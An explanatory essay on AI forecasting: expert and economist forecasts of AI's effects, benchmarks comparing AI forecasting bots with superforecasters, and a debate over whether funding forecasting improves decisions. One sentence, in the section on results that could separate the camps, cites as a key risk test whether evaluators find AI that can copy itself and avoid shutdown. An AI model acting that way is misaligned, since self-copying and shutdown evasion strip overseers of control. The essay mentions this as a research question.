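Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was for slightly slower growth than in the post-war boom. They expected companies to take years to adopt the technology, and they expected ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

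The researchers then divided the variation in the economists' forecasts into parts. For growth to 2030, 84% came from each person's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within a given scenario accounted for 39.7% of the variation, and disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.2%. These results contradict Cunningham's earlier argument that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

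The result depends on how small an effect economists expect rapid progress to have on growth. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, this gap changes a growth forecast by only 0.13 points. For someone who thinks advanced AI would bring growth of 30% a year, as some researchers have discussed, the same gap would change the forecast by more than 3 points. The study included few people with such views, so it provides little evidence about their disagreement with everyone else.

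The scenarios also combined mental work with robotics, so two people who assumed "rapid" progress may have pictured different machines. Karger and colleagues accept that some apparent disagreement about effects could therefore be disagreement about capabilities. They doubt this happened much, because those who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

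Conditional forecasts don't show what causes what. The 2021 paper on reciprocal scoring gives the example of a forecaster who expects more COVID deaths if the government requires masks. The forecaster may think masks save lives but still expect more deaths, because governments are more likely to require masks in a bad outbreak. The paper therefore recommends asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

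The same caution applies to LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four fifths, because a world with rapid progress might also have, for example, weaker regulation or fiercer competition.

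### Results that could separate the camps

A near-term result helps to compare two groups only if they expected different things or would react to it differently. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so the outcome can't show which group was more accurate. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the institute didn't count this because both systems were already public.

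LEAP's groups differ more on how fast AI will improve. Their median dates for AI completing eight-hour software tasks range from 2028 for superforecasters to 2037 for the public. The institute will therefore be able to compare the groups' accuracy long before anyone knows the date of AGI.

An even earlier test comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to a fast view, under which this has a 60% chance of happening, and a slow view, under which the chance is 3%. If it happens, the observer should put 95% on the fast view. If it doesn't, and nobody has slowed development, the observer should lower the fast view to 29%. The fast view would still be a serious possibility, because it included a 40% chance that this wouldn't happen.

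Disagreement about economic effects will take longer to settle. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth to average 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2029, and AI specialists expected 3.7%. Both forecasts had wide ranges, so a result of 3.5% would be consistent with either. The two groups' forecasts differ clearly only for the late 2040s.

Cybercrime losses could provide yearly evidence about one kind of harm. Losses reported to the FBI were almost $21 billion in 2025. The median LEAP expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, respectively. A high total could also reflect better reporting or an unusually bad year for fraud.

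The best test identified so far for forecasts of extinction risk is still whether evaluators find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* notes that most of the project's questions will resolve in 2030, which will show which side's short-run forecasts were better. The paper leaves open how much to trust that side's forecast for 2100.

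## Do machine forecasters replace trained generalists?

Many participants in the adversarial collaboration did a week or more of work. Software can now do similar work for very little money. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a post by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. If the resulting forecasts are as good as a trained generalist's, there is much less reason to train generalists.

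### How an AI forecasting system works

Developers build most systems around a general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT. They add a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). One question in a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. The system built by Cassi, a British startup, would first split such a question into smaller ones, perhaps whether OpenAI had hired banks and how long other companies took to file after hiring theirs. It would then search for recent news and discard anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models would each make a forecast, and another model would review their reasoning and give a final probability.

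Metaculus uses a simpler design for its own bots. It gives the model summaries from a news service and instructs it to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the question could resolve "no", and one way it could resolve "yes". It also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The training course for human forecasters taught much the same habits.

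Developers often run a system several times, take the median, and then correct it for systematic errors. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so many developers move them closer to 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. Some also forbid forecasts very near 0% or 100%, because a single misread news story can then lose all the points gained over a season.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 typically called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the other bots. The 15 best spent about $1.40 per question. It is less clear whether calculating base rates carefully helps. Among that autumn's winners, bots that did so scored better, but *What AI forecasting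 strategy works best?* found no relationship in the following season's survey of 41 bots.

Developers can also rerun a system on old questions, which does not work with people who remember the answers. But a model's training data can contain the answers too, and a search may return pages written after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, but the questions had already resolved, so the Metaculus review did not accept the result as proof. Tests on future events are more convincing.

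### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such test, ForecastBench. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the test sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program uses public data to generate half of them, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over 30 days. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. In the tournament division, developers may use any tools, and their systems have access to the market's price.

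The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173 (lower is better).

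In October 2025 the best model was clearly behind the superforecasters, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 over all questions against their 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably caught up, and that Cassi's had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. For the other systems it was between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference at these p-values does not prove that there is none, and the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

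People had expected this to take longer. In a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Those forecasts were for beating the standard, which is slightly harder than matching it, but a linear extrapolation of earlier models' scores had already given a date of November 2026.

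Good Judgment objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update, and that the institute was comparing improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. It also argues that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little judgement. Some superforecasters on LEAP's panel had raised similar doubts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who expected some system to pass the mark by luck eventually, because so many are tested.

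The company also complained that models copied market prices. In 2025 the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the best model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. To check how common the problem was, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the price it was shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 had done worse and none had done better. The institute's simplest models scored 68.1 on the Brier Index when they saw the price, but would have scored 70.9 by repeating it.

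Copying the market price can't explain why Cassi matched the superforecasters, though, because they had seen the price too. One superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. The small sample is a bigger weakness, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

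Metaculus avoids relying on an old snapshot by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions in its FutureEval tournament. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of those questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, then compared their combined forecasts with those of the Pros.

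The score is the difference between the teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
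| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which was used to calculate the last interval in the table. The gap of 0.26 points is tiny, but the test could easily have missed a real lead of several points for either side. The change since spring is also too small to be meaningful, but the change since mid-2025 is large enough.

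The best people still beat the best individual bots, but only four of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team does not necessarily improve its forecasts. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. The Cup is open to anyone, and no AI had won it before. A high rank depends partly on continuing to answer questions all season, which bots do reliably. One of Metaculus's bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%, but it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

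Some developers point to trading profits instead. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and traders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

These tests can rank the same systems differently because they measure different things. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, and looking up data helps with half of them. FutureEval's questions are written by hand, and some require a number or a choice among several outcomes. In spring 2026 the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions and lost by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but there were only 21 numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice ones. ForecastBench compares each system with a crowd's median forecast, while the Cup ranks individuals, and the winner of any large contest is likely to have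 been lucky.

A single question can also change a season's result. In an earlier season, Metaculus asked what ranking AI bots would reach in one of its own cups. The Pros gave the eventual outcome a probability of 0.7%, and the bots gave it 81%. The difference comes to 100 × ln(0.81 / 0.007) ≈ 475 points, or 4.8 points per question in a season of 99, which is more than the gap in spring 2026.

Evidence from FutureEval weakens part of Good Judgment's case. When the company replied to the institute in July, it could cite Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every season by a large margin. The spring results, published in September, showed a live human team barely ahead. But nobody has yet tested the machines against superforecasters who discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts for months, which is how they did best in the IARPA tournament. The institute planned a new superforecaster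 round for autumn 2026.

### Questions about AI itself

Good average scores don't show that machines forecast AI progress well. Metaculus breaks down its spring results by question type, not by subject. Even a breakdown by subject would be little help, because the 99 questions cover 17 subjects, about six each, and detecting a modest difference in skill on AI could take hundreds of questions.

The few results that exist are mixed. In summer 2026 the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The bots did much better than the Pros on the question about their own ranking, but Metaculus attributes this to the bots' optimism about AI. The bots had failed to find their current rank, whereas the Pros knew that two leading bots stood at 277th and 299th and expected them to stay there.

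Machine forecasters may share the habits that led generalists to underestimate AI. Metaculus instructs its bots to favour the status quo, which is good advice on most subjects but has worked poorly for AI benchmarks. Systems that see a market's price also pick up the crowd's mistakes. When Metaculus tuned a bot's instructions to match its human community's forecasts, the tuned bot earned 2.76 points per question in live forecasting, compared with 4.71 for the original. Other explanations are possible, but the result suggests that bots are unlikely to improve on the crowd by imitating it.

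If a machine forecaster has learned from crowd forecasts, a match between its forecast and that of a superforecaster panel on an AI milestone may add little independent evidence.

Telling a model to adopt a different view doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts say that a model asked to forecast as if it expected AGI soon will raise its forecasts on every AI question without working out what that view implies.

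More technical knowledge might improve forecasts, and models have plenty of it. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of small machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in results (R² = 0.49).

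The paper reports that every model underestimated large changes. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But any sensible forecaster who can't foresee everything will seem too cautious about whatever turned out to be largest. It is fairer to start from the prediction. The slope of Opus's predictions against the results was 0.61, so for each unit of change it predicted, the average actual change was

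0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8 units

By this measure its predictions were slightly too bold. The experiment shows useful intuition about single training runs, but predicting their results is a different task from forecasting where the field will be in two years.

Forecasts of fast-growing quantities may fail in the other direction. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models series of numbers and asked for a range of future values. Some of the series came from Freeciv, a strategy game in which empires grow quickly and sometimes collapse. More capable models forecast better at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse at the longest (−0.42). They had detected the growth and extended it, so the tops of their ranges were far too high when it stopped.

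The same thing happened with COVID cases, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation, but not when growth was linear. Claude Opus 4.6's output included the possibility that Brazil's inflation might stabilise, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

None of the series measured AI progress, but AI revenue and METR's time horizons also grow exponentially, and forecasters who extended those trends have usually done well so far. If the trends broke, the strongest machine forecasters could be the last to allow for it. Yes-or-no questions would not reveal this error, because a forecast that is wrong by a factor of a thousand scores no worse on "will it exceed 100?" than one that is wrong by a factor of two. The institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

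### Conditional and long-range questions

Decisions about AI often depend on conditional questions, such as how a licensing law would change the risk of an accident. The institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. Its experts think top superforecasters are still ahead but expect AI systems to improve gradually, and the institute is preparing a better test. Cassi, by contrast, is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to *Open Thread 461*, a November post on Astral Codex Ten. Customers can't easily check these forecasts, because only one of the two conditions ever comes true.

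Machine forecasters have a clear advantage over human panels in the number of estimates they can make. To separate a policy's effect from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it, a forecaster can estimate the outcome under many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for software, though the software's estimates may not be accurate.

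Researchers can test forecasts of a decision's effect in the game Freeciv by reloading a saved game, changing that one decision and playing it forward many times. They can then compare the true effect with the forecast. The institute plans to do this. Failure in the game would be a strong warning that the forecasts may also fail for real governments, though success would not guarantee that they work there.

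Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved by spring 2026 were mostly those with the shortest deadlines. FutureEval's questions resolve within months. Researchers could score 25-year forecasts today if they came from a model that had read nothing written after 1995, but they would have to train that model from scratch on old text. Telling a current model to forget later events doesn't work. The Metaculus review cites an experiment in which models told to pretend ignorance had Brier scores 52% different from those of models that really didn't know.

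Metaculus's new Autocast tool will answer any question. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which the company's director of product asked it whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool's record on questions that last a few months provides very little evidence about how far to trust its answer to that one.

### What remains for people to do

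Training generalists has probably lost most of its value for short, well-defined questions with plenty of public information. The IARPA training made people only modestly more accurate, whereas a bot that matches a team of professionals costs a dollar or two per question and can answer thousands at once. A new trainee would need years of scored questions to prove they were better than the software.

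The other possibility is that people will do different work. Good Judgment, which has an obvious interest in the claim, says that it uses AI throughout its business but always keeps people involved, and that in a small sample of client work the models have not equalled its superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* comes from the machine-forecasting side of the market but also argues that people will still be needed, because the harder problem may be deciding what to do with a probability. A minister who hears that a milestone has a 30% chance will want to know why, what would change the estimate and which related questions to ask next. Someone also has to word those questions well, because no forecaster, human or machine, can fix a bad question afterwards.

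People and machines can also work together. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. The Pros are allowed to use such tools, so some of their remaining strength may come from AI.

A person who checks a machine's reasoning is less certain to improve its forecasts. Anyone reading the bots' explanations on the cup question would have noticed that the bots had missed their own current ranking. Supplying that fact would have pulled their forecast from 81% towards the Pros' 0.7%, making a good forecast much worse. A reviewer who also knew how quickly new models were improving might have left the forecast unchanged.

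## Have AI forecasts changed decisions?

AI systems have made forecasts cheap, but even a forecast that costs a dollar is a waste of money if nobody acts on it. In 2026, the main complaint about forecasting became that people don't act on the forecasts.

In *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Abramovitch estimates that effective altruist donors have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and that staff and volunteers have put thousands of years of work into it. Donors to other causes can point to hens moved out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and AI bills that passed or nearly passed. Abramovitch knows of no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors care about.

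Abramovitch also argues that if forecasts were so useful, funders would mostly hire teams of forecasters or subsidise markets on the questions they needed answered. Instead, Abramovitch says, they paid for websites, software and tournaments and hoped that someone would find a use for the results. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus* (2026), a third-party copy of a grant record, lists a May 2022 grant of $5.5 million to develop the Metaculus platform. Abramovitch compares forecasting to blockchain, whose enthusiasts had a tool and looked for problems to solve with it.

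The $100 million figure is rough. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, replied that it had never received the millions Abramovitch attributed to it, and Abramovitch promised a correction. But the Swift Centre's representative agreed that forecasting has probably received too much money, most of it misspent on platforms and research.

Abramovitch would rather ask three smart people what they think. A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, replied that this is also forecasting, and that people only know small groups work because someone studied them. In the researcher's data, averaging several forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by another 60%, leaving 16% of the original error. These gains are a good reason to have funded some research on forecasting, but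 they don't show that anyone made a better decision.

### A funding programme opens and closes

When Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate grantmaking area in 2024, Tereick and one colleague ran it full time. They wanted to get more decision-makers to use forecasts, and to make forecasts more accurate on questions that could plausibly influence those people's choices. They said they didn't yet know which kind of project was most promising and expected to try several.

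By 2025 the fund was giving away $15.9 million a year, according to a comment on Abramovitch's essay. It closed on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving gives no reason on the fund's page, so the closure doesn't show that the funder accepted Abramovitch's argument. The key grants that continue through its other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, will presumably compete with other ways of making AI safer. That is a harder test than competing with other forecasting projects. Abramovitch still expected these grants to total at least $5 million a year in 2026 and 2027.

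### What the Forecasting Research Institute claims

Rosenberg, chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied at length in the comments on *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. Rosenberg has an obvious interest in the answer and acknowledged this at the start.

The institute's best public example is a call for grant proposals that Open Philanthropy opened in late 2023, offering money for benchmarks that would test AI agents on difficult, realistic work. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle the debate about AI's near-term impact, and cited the XPT as evidence. Sceptics and worried participants in the tournament had made the same forecasts for benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU, so the scores could not be used to tell which side was right about the danger. The call closed in July 2024 after paying out $25 million.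 Rosenberg says the institute was told that the tournament had contributed to the idea for the call.

Open Philanthropy's call cites the tournament, but nobody can say how much of the $25 million would have gone to benchmarks without it. Open Philanthropy had other reasons for the call, including the rapid progress of models like GPT-4 and researchers' complaints that most tests consisted of short, self-contained questions. The tournament's influence also had little to do with accuracy, since its forecasts for MATH and MMLU were much too low.

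Open Philanthropy gave the institute $100,000 under the same call to work with Steinhardt's research group on a benchmark of language models' forecasting ability. In a companion call, its *Request for Proposals* on the real-world impacts of language models, Open Philanthropy named the XPT as an example of what it wanted to fund. It paid out $2 million under that call, partly for an expert panel that appears to be LEAP. These grants show that forecasting research influenced a funder, but answering Abramovitch would require examples of decisions about something other than forecasting.

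Rosenberg also points to citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports by RAND. These citations show that people who write policy reports find the research useful, but not that it has changed any policy.

Rosenberg's larger claims are that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards they need as models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at British and American government agencies. The institute has shared details with its funders, but most are confidential. The claims are plausible, since companies need estimates of how much their models could help someone make a biological weapon. But outsiders can't tell whether a company tightened or relaxed its safeguards, or whether it would have done the same without the institute. Abramovitch suspects that helping AI companies with their decisions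 does more harm than good.

Rosenberg suggests comparing the institute with think tanks and organisations that publish data, such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. That is a fairer comparison than one with malaria charities, but it supports funding forecasting only if those organisations are themselves worth the money.

Rosenberg concedes that the impact of forecasting research has been "far from the dream I've long had for it". Rosenberg also acknowledges that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that the institute would be more useful if it could identify whom to trust. By Rosenberg's account, the institute has struggled to fit forecasts about possible policies to what decision-makers need. Its studies have also included few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, which makes it hard to test their view against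 the view that change will be more gradual. Rosenberg remains unsure whether the research will have enough impact to be worth doing.

Some of the clearest public evidence of a changed mind comes from Coefficient Giving, the funder that closed the programme. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published less than three weeks before the closure, Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than Berger had. The letter cites the institute's finding that AI reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and experts had predicted, along with measurements from METR and Epoch AI. Berger said that the organisation's leaders were paying more attention to the possibility that AGI is near, and that a new team was preparing projects for that case.

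An organisation that directed over $1 billion in 2025 therefore changed some of its plans partly because old forecasts had turned out wrong. Its technical AI safety grants also grew, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but forecasts probably had less to do with that. Berger attributes the growth to research becoming more tractable and to a new call for proposals.

### When a better probability is worth paying for

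The "value of information" is the amount by which learning something is expected to improve a decision:

Value of information = expected worth of the best choice after learning − expected worth of the best choice now

If nothing the decision-maker could learn would change the choice, the value is zero, however accurate the information is.

Suppose a funder has $1 million for one of two AI safety projects. The quick project would produce safety tests within a year. The slow project would train researchers who do their best work in the 2030s. The funder scores each project by how much good it would do.

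| Project | AGI before 2032 | AGI later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Quick: safety tests | 100 | 40 |
| Slow: training researchers | 20 | 80 |

If p is the probability of AGI before 2032, the expected scores are

Quick project: 100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 60p

Slow project: 20p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 60p

They are equal when p is one third. Below that the funder should choose the slow project, and above it the quick one.

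The funder currently puts the probability at 25%, which gives the slow project 65 points and the quick one 55. A better forecast of 30% would not change the choice, so it would be worth nothing. With a forecast of 50%, the quick project would be worth 70 points and the slow one 50, so the funder would gain 20 points by switching. The size of a revision is a poor guide to its value. A funder who moves from 40% to 90% still chooses the quick project, but a move from 31% to 36% leads to a switch, for a gain of only about 3 points.

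The funder has to decide whether to pay for a forecast before seeing it. Suppose a study will raise the probability to 50% or lower it to 10%. These must average out to the present 25%, so the chance of the higher figure is 37.5%, and the study is worth

0.375 × 20 + 0.625 × 0 = 7.5 points

That is about 12% of the 65 points the grant is already expected to achieve, so the funder should pay at most about $115,000 for the study. If the only possible results were 20% and 30%, the study would be worth nothing. At the 12% rate, a forecasting budget of $15.9 million would pay for itself if it informed about $138 million of grants involving a similar choice. Large funders spend that much on AI safety, but many of their grants would make sense regardless of when AGI arrives.

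Coefficient Giving deliberately looks for such grants. Berger says it spreads its funding across work that seems useful in many different futures. If the funder in the example could also choose a project worth 70 points whatever happens, that project would be the best choice at any probability between 17% and 50%. The same study would then be worth 2.5 points instead of 7.5, because a funder who hedges well has less need of forecasts.

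Real forecasts of AGI fall on both sides of one-third. The median answers of LEAP's experts imply about a 20% chance by 2039, so a funder who trusts them should train researchers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2032 unless someone deliberately slows development, so a funder who trusts them should pay for the tests. The funder would gain far more from learning which group deserves more trust than from moving either group's estimate by a few points. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, wrote in a comment on Abramovitch's essay that no important institution seems able to respond differently to a forecast of 63% and one of 65%.

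### Reasons and numbers

A real funder would have to estimate the scores that were given in the example, and a probability of AGI alone doesn't help with that. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 50% chance, but one expects a single company to automate its research in secret and the other expects several companies to sell steadily better products. Publicly available safety tests would be much less useful if the most advanced system never left the company that built it, so the funder might choose differently depending on which forecaster is right.

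For this reason, many people think the reasoning behind a forecast is often more useful than the number, and Lifland prefers long research projects for a similar reason. Reasoning also lets readers catch mistakes, such as the outdated revenue figure that misled respondents to the 2025 AI survey, and see whether several forecasters have independent evidence or have all read the same report.

Forecasting contests give people little reason to explain their forecasts. Organisers need dozens of questions to tell skill from luck, so entrants do better by making a decent forecast on every question than by studying one in depth. On a prediction market, a trader who publishes a good argument gives away an advantage. Rosenberg thinks forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research, and gives the example of Luca Righetti's work on AI and biological risk, which complements a survey by the institute.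 Righetti advises the institute and co-wrote the survey. Few other topics have research of that kind.

The Founders Pledge employee found a similar attitude while investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security. Almost everyone interviewed regarded good forecasts as something like a side effect. They valued the work that went into them, such as writing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking a problem into parts. These are opinions rather than measured results, but they suggest that an institution may gain more from making its own forecasts than from buying someone else's.

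Good explanations can also mislead. LEAP's panellists gave sensible-sounding reasons why progress on FrontierMath would slow down, and we can tell how far off they were only because they also gave numbers. A report that gives good arguments but no probability is much harder to check against what happens. A decision-maker who has already worked out a threshold, like the funder in the example, may need only the probability.

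### General training or AI-specific work?

In the example, AI-specific work helps mainly with estimating the probability of AGI, while general forecasting skill helps more with the scores. Grantmakers have plenty of past cases to draw on when predicting whether a project will hire the people it needs and finish on time. Coefficient Giving's staff already make such predictions about their grants and use the results to refine their judgement.

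These ordinary questions can matter as much as the date of AGI. If the quick project has only an even chance of being finished, and is worthless otherwise, its expected scores fall from 100 and 40 to 50 and 20. The probability of AGI before 2032 needed to justify choosing it then rises from 33% to 67%, so someone who puts that probability at 50% would no longer choose it. Staff trained to forecast can also use confidential applications and internal data that outside forecasters never see.

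But a funder with well-trained staff would still have to decide whose view of AI to believe, and most of the public evidence that forecasts influence people comes from work about AI. Rosenberg notes that the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours takes AI timelines into account, and that *AI 2027* is the basis of popular videos. This evidence doesn't clearly favour specialists, because the XPT and LEAP both include superforecasters. Influence can also do harm. Someone who abandons a doctorate because a forecast suggests AGI is two years away may regret it if AGI takes twenty.

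Generalists have influence too, though most of it is hard to check. The Swift Centre says it has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy. It earns most of its income from organisations that want help with particular decisions. Their willingness to pay is some evidence against Abramovitch's complaint that forecasters have a tool in search of a problem, but clients also pay for advice that reassures them or impresses others.

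### How to show an effect

The easiest way to test whether a forecast changes a decision is for decision-makers to write down, before they commission it, what they plan to do and what probability would change their minds. Anyone with access to the record can later check whether the forecast crossed that threshold and whether the decision-makers acted on it. If they can't name such a probability, they should probably spend the money on something else.

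An independent evaluator could interview the officials and company staff involved in the confidential cases, then publish a judgement without the details. The evaluator would need to ask them what they had been planning to do before they saw the forecast. The institute's funders have seen some of the evidence, but they paid for the work and have an interest in believing it succeeded.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform is planning one on how forecasts affect decisions. A trial for AI could randomly assign each grant application to be reviewed with no forecast, a probability alone, or a probability with its reasoning. Another could train a random half of the reviewers in general forecasting.

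Such trials would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers normally change their initial decision on 10% of applications, and a forecast raises this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 200 applications per group

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025 and must have considered more applications than that, so a large funder could compare decisions on applications that came with forecasts and applications that didn't. This would show whether forecasts change decisions. Testing whether they improve decisions would also require reviewers to rate the projects' results a few years later, without knowing which applications came with forecasts.
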